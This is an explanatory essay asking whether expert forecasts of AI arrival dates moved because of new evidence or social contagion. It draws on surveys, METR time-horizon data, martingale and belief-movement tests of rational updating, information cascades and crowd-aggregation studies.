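# Do shifts in expert forecasts of AI track new evidence or social contagion?

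## What has shifted, and what could explain it?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing every task that human workers do. The timelines of AI researchers, practised forecasters and the heads of AI companies have moved a long way in recent years. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of beating humans at every task by 2060, and in a 2023 survey that date fell to 2047 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the equivalent date for a "general AI system" was about fifty years away in 2020 and had moved to 2033 by February 2026, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Several well-known forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier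 again in 2026.

These experts may have learned something about AI and adjusted their forecasts. Or the mood may have changed, and they adopted new dates from one another. Another possibility is that nobody changed their mind, and whoever collected the forecasts asked different people or worded the questions differently.

### What a median date is

A timeline usually comes as probabilities by year: 10% by one date, 50% by a later one. The median date is the year at which the probability reaches 50%. For a single forecaster that is simple enough. For a group, someone has to combine the answers. Grace and colleagues asked each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, and averaged the curves:

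F(t) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(t)

Here Fᵢ(t) is researcher i's probability that the milestone arrives by year t, and the group's median date is the t at which F(t) = 0.5. Both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

These curves are rather flat, so modest changes in probability produce large changes in date. The 2022 curve reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060, and a straight line between those points passes through about 33% in 2047. The thirteen-year fall therefore amounts, very roughly, to the group raising its probability for 2047 from a third to a half, which is a real revision but sounds less dramatic.

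### Who makes the forecasts

Timelines come from surveys, from forecasting platforms and markets, and from named individuals.

The research project AI Impacts runs the longest-running survey, which produced the 2060 and 2047 figures. It has surveyed people who have published at leading AI venues four times since 2016, with a new set of respondents each time. In 2023 it contacted about 20,000 researchers and 15% took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveys the same panel every month. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments).

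Anyone can post a forecast on Metaculus and change it at any time, and about 1,900 people have done so on the general AI question. Prediction markets are similar, except that participants stake money on the outcome. Individuals are the most informative in one respect, because they often explain their forecasts. For example, the AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, publishes its forecast dates every few months and lists the reasons for each change.

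None of these groups is an obvious authority. 80,000 Hours notes that AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill at forecasting, that Metaculus users seem to be people unusually interested in AI, and that superforecasters earned their reputations on near-term political and economic questions. Company leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but they also need to raise money, which could bias their forecasts.

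### What counts as AGI

Much of the public argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. The survey instead uses two milestones of its own. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines, with no human help, can outdo people at every task and cost less. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when the same holds for whole occupations, so that a machine could do anyone's job to a higher standard and for less money. Both milestones concern feasibility, not adoption.

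In 2023 the two dates were 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. One would expect them to be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The FAOL curve is also very flat. It rises from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, about half a percentage point a year, so a five-point change in the forecast probabilities can move the median by a decade or more.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Source | Median date | Date of forecast |
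|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Grace and colleagues | 2047 | Autumn 2023 |
| FAOL | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Grace and colleagues | 2116 | Autumn 2023 |
| AGI (expert panel) | A commercial system beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the labor cost | Forecasting Research Institute | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
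| General AI system | A four-part test that includes robotics | Metaculus | November 2030 | Later in 2026 |
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software | AI Futures Project | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Early 2026 |

The third row's median of 2050 is conditional on most panelists agreeing, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert on that panel gave this an 80% chance. That implies a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so the panel's unconditional median would fall some years after 2050.

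The wording of a question affects forecasts even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the probability of HLMI by certain years, and the other half for the years in which they expected certain probabilities. The first group put the median 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away. Definitions do not account for all the disagreement, however. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different dates.

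### The measurement that many forecasters use

Much of the recent argument depends on one series of measurements. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, hires skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human completion time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is read from the same curve and is shorter.

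*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the metric, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Going from a two-hour horizon to a working month of 160 hours takes log₂(80), or about 6.3 doublings. If doubling continues, that would take 44 months at seven months per doubling, or 25 months at four.

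The forecaster has to choose both a doubling time and the horizon that would count as arrival, and neither is settled. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon corresponds to their Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes further limits of the metric. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person new to the project two hours, not to how long the AI works alone. The tasks are self-contained and come almost entirely from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Since May 2026 METR has also warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

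### What can make a forecast move

New evidence about AI is the obvious explanation. In early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the reasons. METR had measured several new models, the trend looked faster, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

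Better reasoning about old evidence can move a forecast just as far. The same forecasters' first model did not account for improvements getting harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. No AI system had changed when they added this effect, but it still moved their dates one to two years later, according to an early 2026 article by 80,000 Hours on the previous year's swings.

Other people can also influence forecasts, through deference or herding, which look alike from outside. Forecasters who defer rely on someone else's forecast because they trust that person's judgement, so they believe the number they publish. Forecasters who herd report a number closer to other people's than their own information supports, perhaps for fear of looking foolish alone, and may privately believe a different one.

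Salience is how readily something comes to mind, whether or not it is informative. 80,000 Hours describes several long-standing worries that became prominent in the second half of 2025, including that AI systems do not learn skills on the job as a new employee does. But a year without visible progress on that problem is itself a small piece of evidence, so even in this case salience is hard to separate from new evidence.

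Hype, meaning claims inflated by the interests of those who make or spread them, could shorten the timelines of anyone who takes them at face value. 80,000 Hours thought some of the excitement of February 2026 was probably "hype feeding on itself", but also that the models had become much more useful.

A group's forecast can also shift when nobody changes their mind. A composition effect is a change in the forecast caused by a change in who is answering. This could have affected the 2023 survey, which drew on six venues where the 2022 survey drew on two, but Grace and colleagues found that the wider pool made no notable difference. Forecasts can also shift because the question changes. In an individual's forecasts this may go unnoticed, as when someone uses "AGI" to mean something easier than they meant in an earlier year.

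### Why evidence and contagion overlap

Another person's forecast can be evidence, so revisions can't simply be sorted into good ones that follow evidence and bad ones that follow people. The AI Futures Project argues for this in a footnote. If nobody at the AI companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that it will happen by then. It follows that the presence of people there who do think so must raise the probability.

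How much these researchers' predictions should raise a forecaster's probability of early automation depends on the ratio between how likely they would be to make them if it were coming and how likely if it were not. People who join AI companies tend to be optimists, and their employers gain from optimism, so the researchers might well make much the same predictions either way. The ratio would then be only a little above one. The AI Futures Project gives these claims little weight. So a forecaster deciding how far to defer to the researchers already takes possible hype into account.

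People can also revise their forecasts at the same time without copying anyone. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Within days the AI Futures forecasters all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called the METR report the biggest single influence on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects revisions that others made in response to it, including those of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When many forecasters shorten their timelines in the same fortnight, the cause could be contagion or a single report that they all read.

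If the report is the only link between two forecasters, someone who knows how each responds to such reports can't predict one's new date any better by learning the other's. If learning it does help, one has influenced the other or they share another source. In practice, forecasters usually both share sources and influence each other. Christiano and Patel also recorded a podcast together that month. The METR figure was itself partly a judgement. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so readers who revised because of the figure were deferring to METR as well as learning about Anthropic.

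People do go wrong when they count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3. A report comes out that is twice as likely if AGI is that close as if it is not. The odds become 2 to 3, or 40%. A colleague then announces a shorter timeline after reading the same report. If the forecaster treats the announcement as new evidence of equal strength, the odds become 4 to 3, or 57%, and the last seventeen points come from counting the report twice.

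Summaries of the field can contain the same error. Sarma and colleagues argue that surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models are independent methods, so their agreement on earlier dates strengthens the signal. The methods are separate, but the people using them have seen the same model releases and, in many cases, the same METR chart, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

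### How to tell the causes apart

The simplest check is whether forecasts shifted when new evidence appeared. The survey's HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen in the next fourteen months, which included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. But those months also brought two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI. A striking new system brings both evidence and attention, and a survey held every year or so cannot separate their effects. Forecasts that people can revise daily separate them somewhat better.

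A forecaster's stated reasons help show whether a shift tracks evidence, particularly when the forecaster said beforehand what they were looking for. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding arguments for very fast progress that year somewhat persuasive. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. Instead, the time horizon doubled about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024, which was faster but not a great leap. Anyone can check that reasoning against METR's data. Reasons given only after a forecast has changed deserve more suspicion, and hardly anyone will list herding among them.

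A matched panel, in which the same people answer the same question at two dates, removes the composition effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of 264 people who were asked twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact will be. Any shift in such a panel's forecasts means that some members changed their answers, though they could have been influenced by each other.

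The spread between forecasters is informative in a less obvious way. Suppose each person moves the same fraction w of the way towards the group's average curve:

Fᵢ′(t) = (1 − w) Fᵢ(t) + w F(t)

The average of the new curves is still F(t), so conforming to the crowd narrows the spread without changing the group's median date. Copying can shift the group only if people copy someone away from the middle, such as the author of a widely read scenario, or if those with late dates move more than those with early ones. A narrower spread doesn't prove copying, because new evidence can also bring forecasts together. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on AI tests. A year of fast gains should therefore surprise the others more and bring the two groups closer.

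Finally, revisions that follow evidence should generally make forecasts more accurate. Nobody can score an AGI date yet, so people score forecasts of nearer outcomes, such as test results and company revenue. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, did this for the preceding eighteen months and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had mostly expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. This counts against the view that timelines shortened mainly because of hype. It is weaker evidence about how any one forecaster arrived at a date, since a copied forecast can still turn out to be right.

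## How would a rational forecaster's numbers move over time?

A large shift in a forecast may be justified. To judge whether it is, we need to know how a fully rational person's forecast would have moved. Probability theory gives a rule for how one person's probability for one event should behave as that person learns more, and applying it doesn't require knowing when AGI will arrive.

### No predictable direction on average

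Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale if its expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. A rational forecaster's probabilities form one. Writing pₜ for the probability at time t:

E[pₜ₊₁ | what the forecaster knows at t] = pₜ

This holds because today's probability is already an average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold after learning more, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose the forecaster who gives AGI by 2030 a 25% chance is waiting for a report that has a 60% chance of appearing if AGI is that close and a 30% chance otherwise. The report's overall chance of appearing is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 37.5%. The forecaster should move to 40% if it appears and to 16% if it does not. The average is 0.375 × 40% + 0.625 × 16% = 25%, the starting probability.

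A forecaster can break the rule by jumping to 40% when the report appears and staying at 25% when it doesn't. Such a forecaster will drift towards shorter timelines whether or not AGI is near. Day-to-day momentum on Metaculus would also break the rule, since the last change would predict the average direction of the next one.

A rational forecaster can predict which way their probability will probably move, as long as the expected change is zero. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. There is a 99% chance that this person's probability will rise by one point and a 1% chance that it will fall by ninety-nine, so the expected change is zero.

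The same arithmetic limits how likely a large rise can be. If there is a chance c that a probability p will grow x-fold, the average of its possible future values is at least c × xp. That average has to equal p, so c can't be more than 1/x. As Carlsmith puts it, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold.

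Carlsmith found that his own numbers had failed a check of this kind. He had put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%, which together imply a risk of about 8% if such AI is built by then. On reflection, he expected to be considerably more worried than that once he actually faced such a system, so the 5% was already too low.

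The same check works for timelines. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance and thinks AI agents will more likely than not be completing month-long software projects by the end of next year. If seeing that happen would raise the forecast to 40%, today's forecast should already be above 20%. A rational forecaster's timeline therefore shortens mainly when progress is surprising. A product launch that went much as predicted should change the forecast little, however vivid it was.

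As Carlsmith also says, this is no reason to keep an old number just for consistency. Real forecasters change their minds by thinking harder about old evidence, as the AI Futures Project did when it corrected its first model. Such a rethink satisfies the rule as long as the forecaster could not have foreseen, on average, which way it would move the number.

### A date that slips every year

A rational forecaster's numbers can easily move in one direction for a long time. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and the same chance of arriving in each year that begins without it. That yearly chance h solves (1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.5, which gives 6.7%. If AGI arrives in the first year, the forecast goes to 100%. If it doesn't, nine years remain, and the forecast falls to 1 − 0.933⁹, or 46.4%. The probability-weighted average of these two forecasts is 0.067 × 100% + 0.933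 × 46.4% = 50%, as the rule requires.

The yearly chance of AGI has not changed, so the forecaster's median is still ten years away, and the median date is now one year later than it was.

| Years passed without AGI | Chance of AGI by the original ten-year date | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Year 10 |
| 1 | 46.4% | Year 11 |
| 5 | 29.3% | Year 15 |
| 9 | 6.7% | Year 19 |

This forecaster has a 50% chance of lowering the probability ten times in a row and never raising it. Someone with these beliefs should keep saying that AGI is ten years away until it arrives, though people tend to mock forecasters who do this.

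Unlike the probability, the median date does not follow the martingale rule. There is a 93.3% chance that AGI does not arrive and the median slips by one year, and a 6.7% chance that AGI arrives, which moves the date nine years earlier. On average the median therefore moves about a third of a year later, and the forecaster can predict this. The mean date does follow the rule. It starts 1/0.067, or 14.9, years away, and has a 93.3% chance of slipping by one year and a 6.7% chance of moving 13.9 years earlier, so its expected change is zero.

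Tom Davidson used a model of this type to forecast AGI. As Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains, the model treats each calendar year as a trial at building AGI with a constant but unknown chance of success. Each year without AGI lowers the estimate of that chance, so the median date slips faster than it would if the chance were known. In a simple version, the forecaster starts with a 1 in 11 chance for the first year, which becomes 1 in 12 after one failure, 1 in 13 after two, and so on. The median is ten years away at the start and eleven years away a year later, so it slips by two calendar years for each year that passes.

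In such models, the passage of time alone pushes dates later. Most published timelines have instead moved earlier since 2020. Either the forecasters saw evidence strong enough to outweigh the effect of time, or they changed their dates for a worse reason.

A crowd's steady movement towards a view is also weak evidence that the people who held it first were better forecasters. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives 80% to each of a set of events, meaning that about 80% of them happen, and a contrarian gives each of them 95%. In four cases out of five the crowd will move towards the contrarian. Yet the contrarian's average squared error is 0.18 and the crowd's is 0.16, so the crowd was the better forecaster. The consensus later moved towards people who held short timelines early, which is some evidence in their favour, but a single question can't distinguish foresight from overconfidence.

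### Movement and uncertainty

The martingale rule concerns averages over futures that mostly never happen, which makes it hard to check. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned it into something measurable. Their idea is that someone who keeps changing their mind ought, on average, to be getting more certain. They define two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability:

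m = Σ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²

Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and is zero when p is 0% or 100%. A rational forecaster's expected movement between any two dates equals the expected reduction in uncertainty between them.

The proof takes one line of algebra. Over a single step from p to p′, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

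The forecaster already knows p, and the expected value of p′ is p, so the right-hand side averages zero. This holds for every update, so the result can be summed over all of them. If the forecaster eventually learns the answer, the final uncertainty is zero, so expected total movement equals the initial uncertainty.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with a person forecasting whether two fair coins will both land heads. The starting probability is 1/4, so the starting uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16.

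| Coins | Probability of two heads over time | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, and their average movement is 3/16. Any other way of finding out if an event with a prior of 1/4 happens would give the same average, whether the news came all at once or gradually.

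A rational forecaster might revise often. Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* considers a forecaster who starts with a 50% probability of an AI catastrophe and always moves by one percentage point. Each step adds 0.0001 to movement and the total has to average 0.25, so the forecaster makes 2,500 revisions on average before learning the answer. Over ten years, that is nearly five a week.

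A commenter objected that this depends entirely on when the evidence arrives. If the 50% were the probability of a catastrophe that was equally likely at any time in the next ten years, the typical weekly change would be about a tenth of a point, and the only large change would come with the catastrophe itself. Kwa and the commenter eventually agreed that some reasonable models give weekly one-point changes and others do not. Superforecasters do make many small revisions, and these seem to help their accuracy. So neither frequent revisions nor long periods without any are suspicious by themselves.

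### What forecasters and markets do

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to a forecasting tournament in which 3,408 volunteers gave probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The organisers encouraged them to revise their forecasts and paid them for taking part, not for accuracy. Movement was 1.20 times the reduction in uncertainty, whereas the two would be equal on average for a rational forecaster.

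Random error in reporting also inflates movement. By the paper's calculation, for error to explain the excess, someone whose real belief was 50% would have had to report numbers with a standard deviation of 13 points, which seems too large to be plausible. The excess also looked like a personal trait. Among forecasters with an above-average number of assessments, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

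Augenblick and Rabin simulated four faults that can produce such a result. Overreacting to new evidence and base-rate neglect (giving too little weight to prior beliefs) cause too much movement, while underreacting to evidence and reading it as confirming what one already thinks cause too little. Even mild base-rate neglect causes excess movement. In their simulation, where each piece of evidence pointed the right way 75% of the time, a forecaster who shrank the prior log-odds by 5% at each step moved 14% too much, and one who shrank them by 15% moved 66% too much.

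People who suspect that salience drives AI timelines have in mind something close to base-rate neglect, in which forecasters give too much weight to the latest launch or disappointment and too little to earlier evidence. Such forecasters can still do well on calibration, the usual measure of a forecasting record. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a forecaster who forgot everything except the latest signal could be perfectly calibrated at every horizon while endlessly changing their mind and never becoming more certain.

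Markets came closer to the rational benchmark. Augenblick and Rabin treated prices during play in 286,257 sports events on Betfair, a large British betting exchange, as probabilities. Movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 4.6%, and by only 1.2% once they removed very small trades. By contrast, Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, ran the test on the wage expectations of a nationally representative sample and found that movement was 5.18 times the reduction in uncertainty.

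The near equality on Betfair is less impressive than it looks, because it is an average in which too much movement early in the games offset too little movement late in them.

### Weak and strong signals

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, proposed that people react too much to weak news and too little to strong news because they are unsure how much it should count. They generally know which way a piece of news points, but they treat it as being of middling strength.

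The first experiment had 500 participants and used two decks of cards. The green deck held more spades than diamonds, and the purple deck held more diamonds than spades. Participants saw one card from a deck chosen at random and estimated the probability that the deck was green. The experimenters varied how informative the card was by changing the mix of suits. Bayes' rule gives the correct answer in each case, so they could measure each participant's error exactly.

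Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. When the card had at least a two-in-three chance of matching its deck's main suit, people moved too little, as earlier studies had found. When the chance was between three in five and two in three, they made no consistent error. Below three in five they moved too much, and with very weak cards they behaved as if the evidence were twice as strong as it was, so a card that should take someone from 50% to 51% would take them to 52%. A follow-up that varied the starting probability found the same pattern.

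Because drawing cards is far from real forecasting, the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans for a team's chance of winning as a hypothetical game went on. A basket in the first quarter is weak evidence of who will win, while one late in the fourth is strong evidence. The fans overreacted in the first quarter and underreacted in the fourth, switching in the third. About twenty years of prices for options on the S&P 500 share index showed a similar pattern. Months before an option expired, the probabilities implied by its price moved back and forth daily while uncertainty hardly fell. In the last two weeks, movement was equal to or less than the fall in uncertainty.

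Most forecasters put AGI years away, and a single model release is weak evidence about a date that far off. If the pattern carries over, forecasters will overreact to ordinary AI news and underreact to rare strong evidence. Their revisions over a year would then include a lot of noise, and they would need several revisions to account fully for a real change in the pace of progress.

That is an extrapolation, and it could fail because the theory assumes that people know which way the evidence points. With AI they often don't. Someone could see a model that scores well on tests but struggles at real work as a sign of progress or of a missing ingredient. Augenblick and colleagues expect people to stay close to their earlier view in such cases, and so to underreact.

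### Why the test cannot settle the AI case

Suppose a rational forecaster's probability of AGI by some date starts at 50%. The expected total movement is then 0.25. The total can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 0.25. So a total above 5 is grounds for rejecting rationality at the usual 95% level. Augenblick and Rabin lower the cutoff to 2.69 by also using a limit on how spread out the totals can be.

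A change from 40% to 60%, or back again, adds 0.04. A forecaster would need about 68 of these changes to pass 2.69, which would take 17 years at one revision a quarter. Augenblick and Rabin also prove a tighter cutoff of 2.07, and their simulations suggest the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. Passing 1.31 would still take 33 changes, or just over eight years at the same pace.

Underreaction is even harder to detect in a single forecaster, because no cutoff for total movement can identify it from one sequence of forecasts. In the constant-risk example, the person who lowers the probability ten years in a row is perfectly rational, but their total movement is only 0.026, about a tenth of the expected amount.

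Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test once the total movement across all the sequences reaches at least 3. Fifty AI forecasters with modest revisions could reach that quickly, but the test also needs the sequences to be independent. Combining many forecasters helped in the geopolitical tournament, which had 291 separate events to supply independent sequences. AGI is one event, so if fifty people shorten their timelines after the same METR report, that is closer to one observation than to fifty.

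While the answer is unknown, the result also depends on which date one follows. Suppose that over a year a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2030 climbs from 10% to 50% in four equal steps, while the probability for 2050 climbs from 50% to 90% in the same way. Movement is 0.04 in both cases. The first climb raises uncertainty by 0.16, so the forecaster shows an excess of 0.20 and looks erratic. The second reduces uncertainty by 0.16, so the same forecaster shows a shortfall of 0.12 and looks sluggish. For a rational person, these effects average out over many resolved questions but not over one unresolved question.

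Augenblick and Rabin's test detects a tendency to return towards 50%, and they expect other tests to be better at detecting a steady drift towards one particular answer. Contagion could take either form. If a mood raises someone's forecast for a month and then fades, the forecast moves without any gain in certainty, which is what the test measures. But if someone adopts a famous forecaster's probability and keeps it, their forecast changes only once, and the sequence of forecasts doesn't show that the change came from copying.

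### When forecasters publish only a date

A more basic problem with the AI record is that the test needs probabilities for a fixed event, while most individuals publish a date. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces the forecasts of Kokotajlo and Lifland back as far as 2018 using median arrival dates, because more past data exists for medians than for any other figure.

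Suppose first that the published figure is an expected date. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values can be almost certain to occur under some rational process. A forecaster might expect AGI in 2050, then 2047, then 2044, moving three years earlier at every update. This is rational if each update has a 99% chance of moving the date three years earlier and a 1% chance of moving it 297 years later, because the expected change is then zero. Over a few updates, an outsider would almost always see only the moves to earlier dates.

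Knowing a rational forecaster's initial variance lets us calculate how much movement to expect, because the squared changes in their expected date should add up, on average, to that variance. If the standard deviation is 15 years, the variance is 225, and a single 13-year revision adds 169 to the total. If we don't know the variance, the earliest and latest dates the forecaster thinks possible still limit how large it can be.

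Few people who give an AGI timeline can mean an expected date. The April 2026 post *what do you mean by a two year agi timeline* notes that the expected date is undefined for anyone who gives some probability to AGI never arriving, and says most people probably mean the median.

The limit is at least as severe for medians, as an example adapted from Augenblick and Rabin, who use it for another purpose, shows. Suppose two rival lines of research take turns at a risky step, and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending that line for good. AGI arrives in 2030 if the second line fails first and in 2060 if the first does. The probability of 2030 is 49.975% when the first line is about to take its turn and 50.025% when the second is. A rational forecaster's median date therefore jumps between 2060 and 2030 after every turn until one line fails. There is about a 90% chance that the jumps continue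 for a hundred turns, even though the probability of 2030 changes by only 0.05 percentage points each time.

Nothing in that record would look odd from the variance or the range of possible dates, because the forecaster's variance is only about 225 throughout. The steepness of the forecaster's curve near its middle matters instead. Real curves are less extreme, but some, such as the researchers' curve for the full automation of labor, are flat enough for this to make a difference.

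*Distributions of Posterior Quantiles via Matching* (Kolotilin and Wolitzky, 2024) works out which later medians a rational person can have, given the whole curve they hold now. The chance that their later median falls before a given date is at most twice the probability they now give to AGI by that date. This follows from the rule that limits the chance that a probability doubles, because a median of 2029 requires the probability of AGI by 2029 to have reached 50%.

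In the 2022 survey, the combined curve for HLMI reached 10% in 2029. A single rational person holding that curve should have thought it at most 20% likely that their median would ever fall before 2029. The actual fall, to 2047, is well inside the limit. The 2022 curve gave HLMI roughly a one-third chance of arriving by then, so the same person could have thought a fall that far up to about two-thirds likely. Kolotilin and Wolitzky also show that a suitable source of information could produce any pattern of later medians within these limits, so this one comparison can't tell us anything more about whether the forecasts moved rationally.

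Median dates alone therefore can't show that a forecaster has moved too much, but repeatedly publishing the full curve would allow a better test. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, prove that a calibrated forecaster's successive curves follow the martingale rule at every point if each new forecast uses all the information in the earlier ones. The probability for each year, such as 2030 or 2040, must then follow the rule separately.

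This has a consequence that can be checked before AGI arrives. If we draw a year at random from the newer curve and look up the probability the older curve gave to arrival by that year, a rational forecaster's results should, over many revisions, spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Wilkinson and Ferro build their test on values of this kind. The test requires no guess about the forecaster's variance, but it does require a long record. After a small revision the two curves are nearly the same, so the results are spread almost evenly whether or not the forecaster had a good reason to revise.

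## What happens when forecasters can see one another's answers?

Copying is easier to study in groups than in one person's record. Most of the research covers cases where the answer is soon known, such as company earnings, economic statistics and factual questions. In most of these studies, people who see other forecasts move towards them. Whether this is harmful depends on whom they copy, and on whether one cares about each person's forecast or the average.

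### Cascades, reputation and double counting

In a simple model, people announce in turn whether they think AGI will arrive by 2035. Both answers start out equally likely, and each person has private evidence with a 70% chance of pointing the right way. The first person announces the answer their evidence favors. If the second agrees, those two announcements outweigh the third person's private evidence. The third then gives the same answer regardless of that evidence, and so does everyone after them.

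Economists call this an information cascade. A hundred people may agree on the basis of only two people's evidence. The first two are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. If they disagree, the process in effect starts again (assuming that anyone left at 50–50 follows their own evidence). The group therefore settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time (9/58), whereas a majority vote of a hundred people who had not heard each other's answers would almost never be wrong.

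Cascades happen because a yes or no reveals so little about the evidence behind it. If the first person had said "70%", the second would have said 84% or 50% depending on their own evidence, and the third could have worked out what that evidence was. Forecasters who publish probabilities are therefore less prone to cascades than people who say only that they have "short timelines".

Concern for reputation can also make forecasters conform, because someone who is wrong along with everyone else can say that nobody saw it coming. It could also make opinion seem to change suddenly. If many researchers privately expected AGI early but thought saying so would hurt their reputations, the rest would feel freer to admit their early dates once a few respected people announced theirs. The median published date would then move earlier without any new evidence about AI.

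Honest forecasters can double count evidence, and the error grows as more people repeat the same report. Suppose a forecaster starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and a report should double those odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. If the forecaster hears about the report from four people and counts each account as separate evidence, the odds double four times, to 16 to 4, or 80%. To avoid this, the forecaster has to ask what each of the four knows apart from the report. If one of them also had independent evidence of the same strength, the odds should double twice, to 4 to 4, or 50%.

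### Individuals improve and the average gets worse

*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) studied Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. About a third of the users were financial professionals, and the rest included students and people working in other industries. Before making a forecast, a user could open a page that showed the company's past earnings, the current average forecast and every individual forecast. Da and Huang could see from the website's records who had opened the page.

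Da and Huang examined 2,147 earnings announcements between 2012 and 2015. Users who had looked at the page showing others' forecasts made individual errors about 0.7 cents per share smaller than users who had not. But Da and Huang estimate that the consensus, or average forecast, was 3.8 cents less accurate if everyone had looked than if nobody had, a large difference relative to the median error of 3 cents. This estimate compares two extremes, since on average only 36% of an announcement's forecasts were made after looking. Still, when they split each announcement's forecasts by whether the user had looked, the average from users who had not looked was more accurate 59% of the time.

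The explanation is an identity. If c is the average of n forecasts fᵢ and z is the true value, then

(c − z)² = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − z)² − (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − c)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the diversity of their forecasts. For example, suppose a company will earn 100 cents per share, and two forecasters privately expect 90 and 114. In the second row of the table, the second forecaster sees the first one's answer and moves towards it.

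| | Forecasts | Average | Individuals' squared error | Diversity | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other | 90, 114 | 102 | 148 | 144 | 4 |
| Second sees the first | 90, 104 | 97 | 58 | 49 | 9 |

The second forecaster was right to move, but the average got worse because the two errors no longer cancel out. Deferring to others can make sense for a forecaster and still make the average less accurate. Conversely, Estimize users tended to give their own information more weight than was good for their individual accuracy, and Da and Huang think this overconfidence may have helped the consensus.

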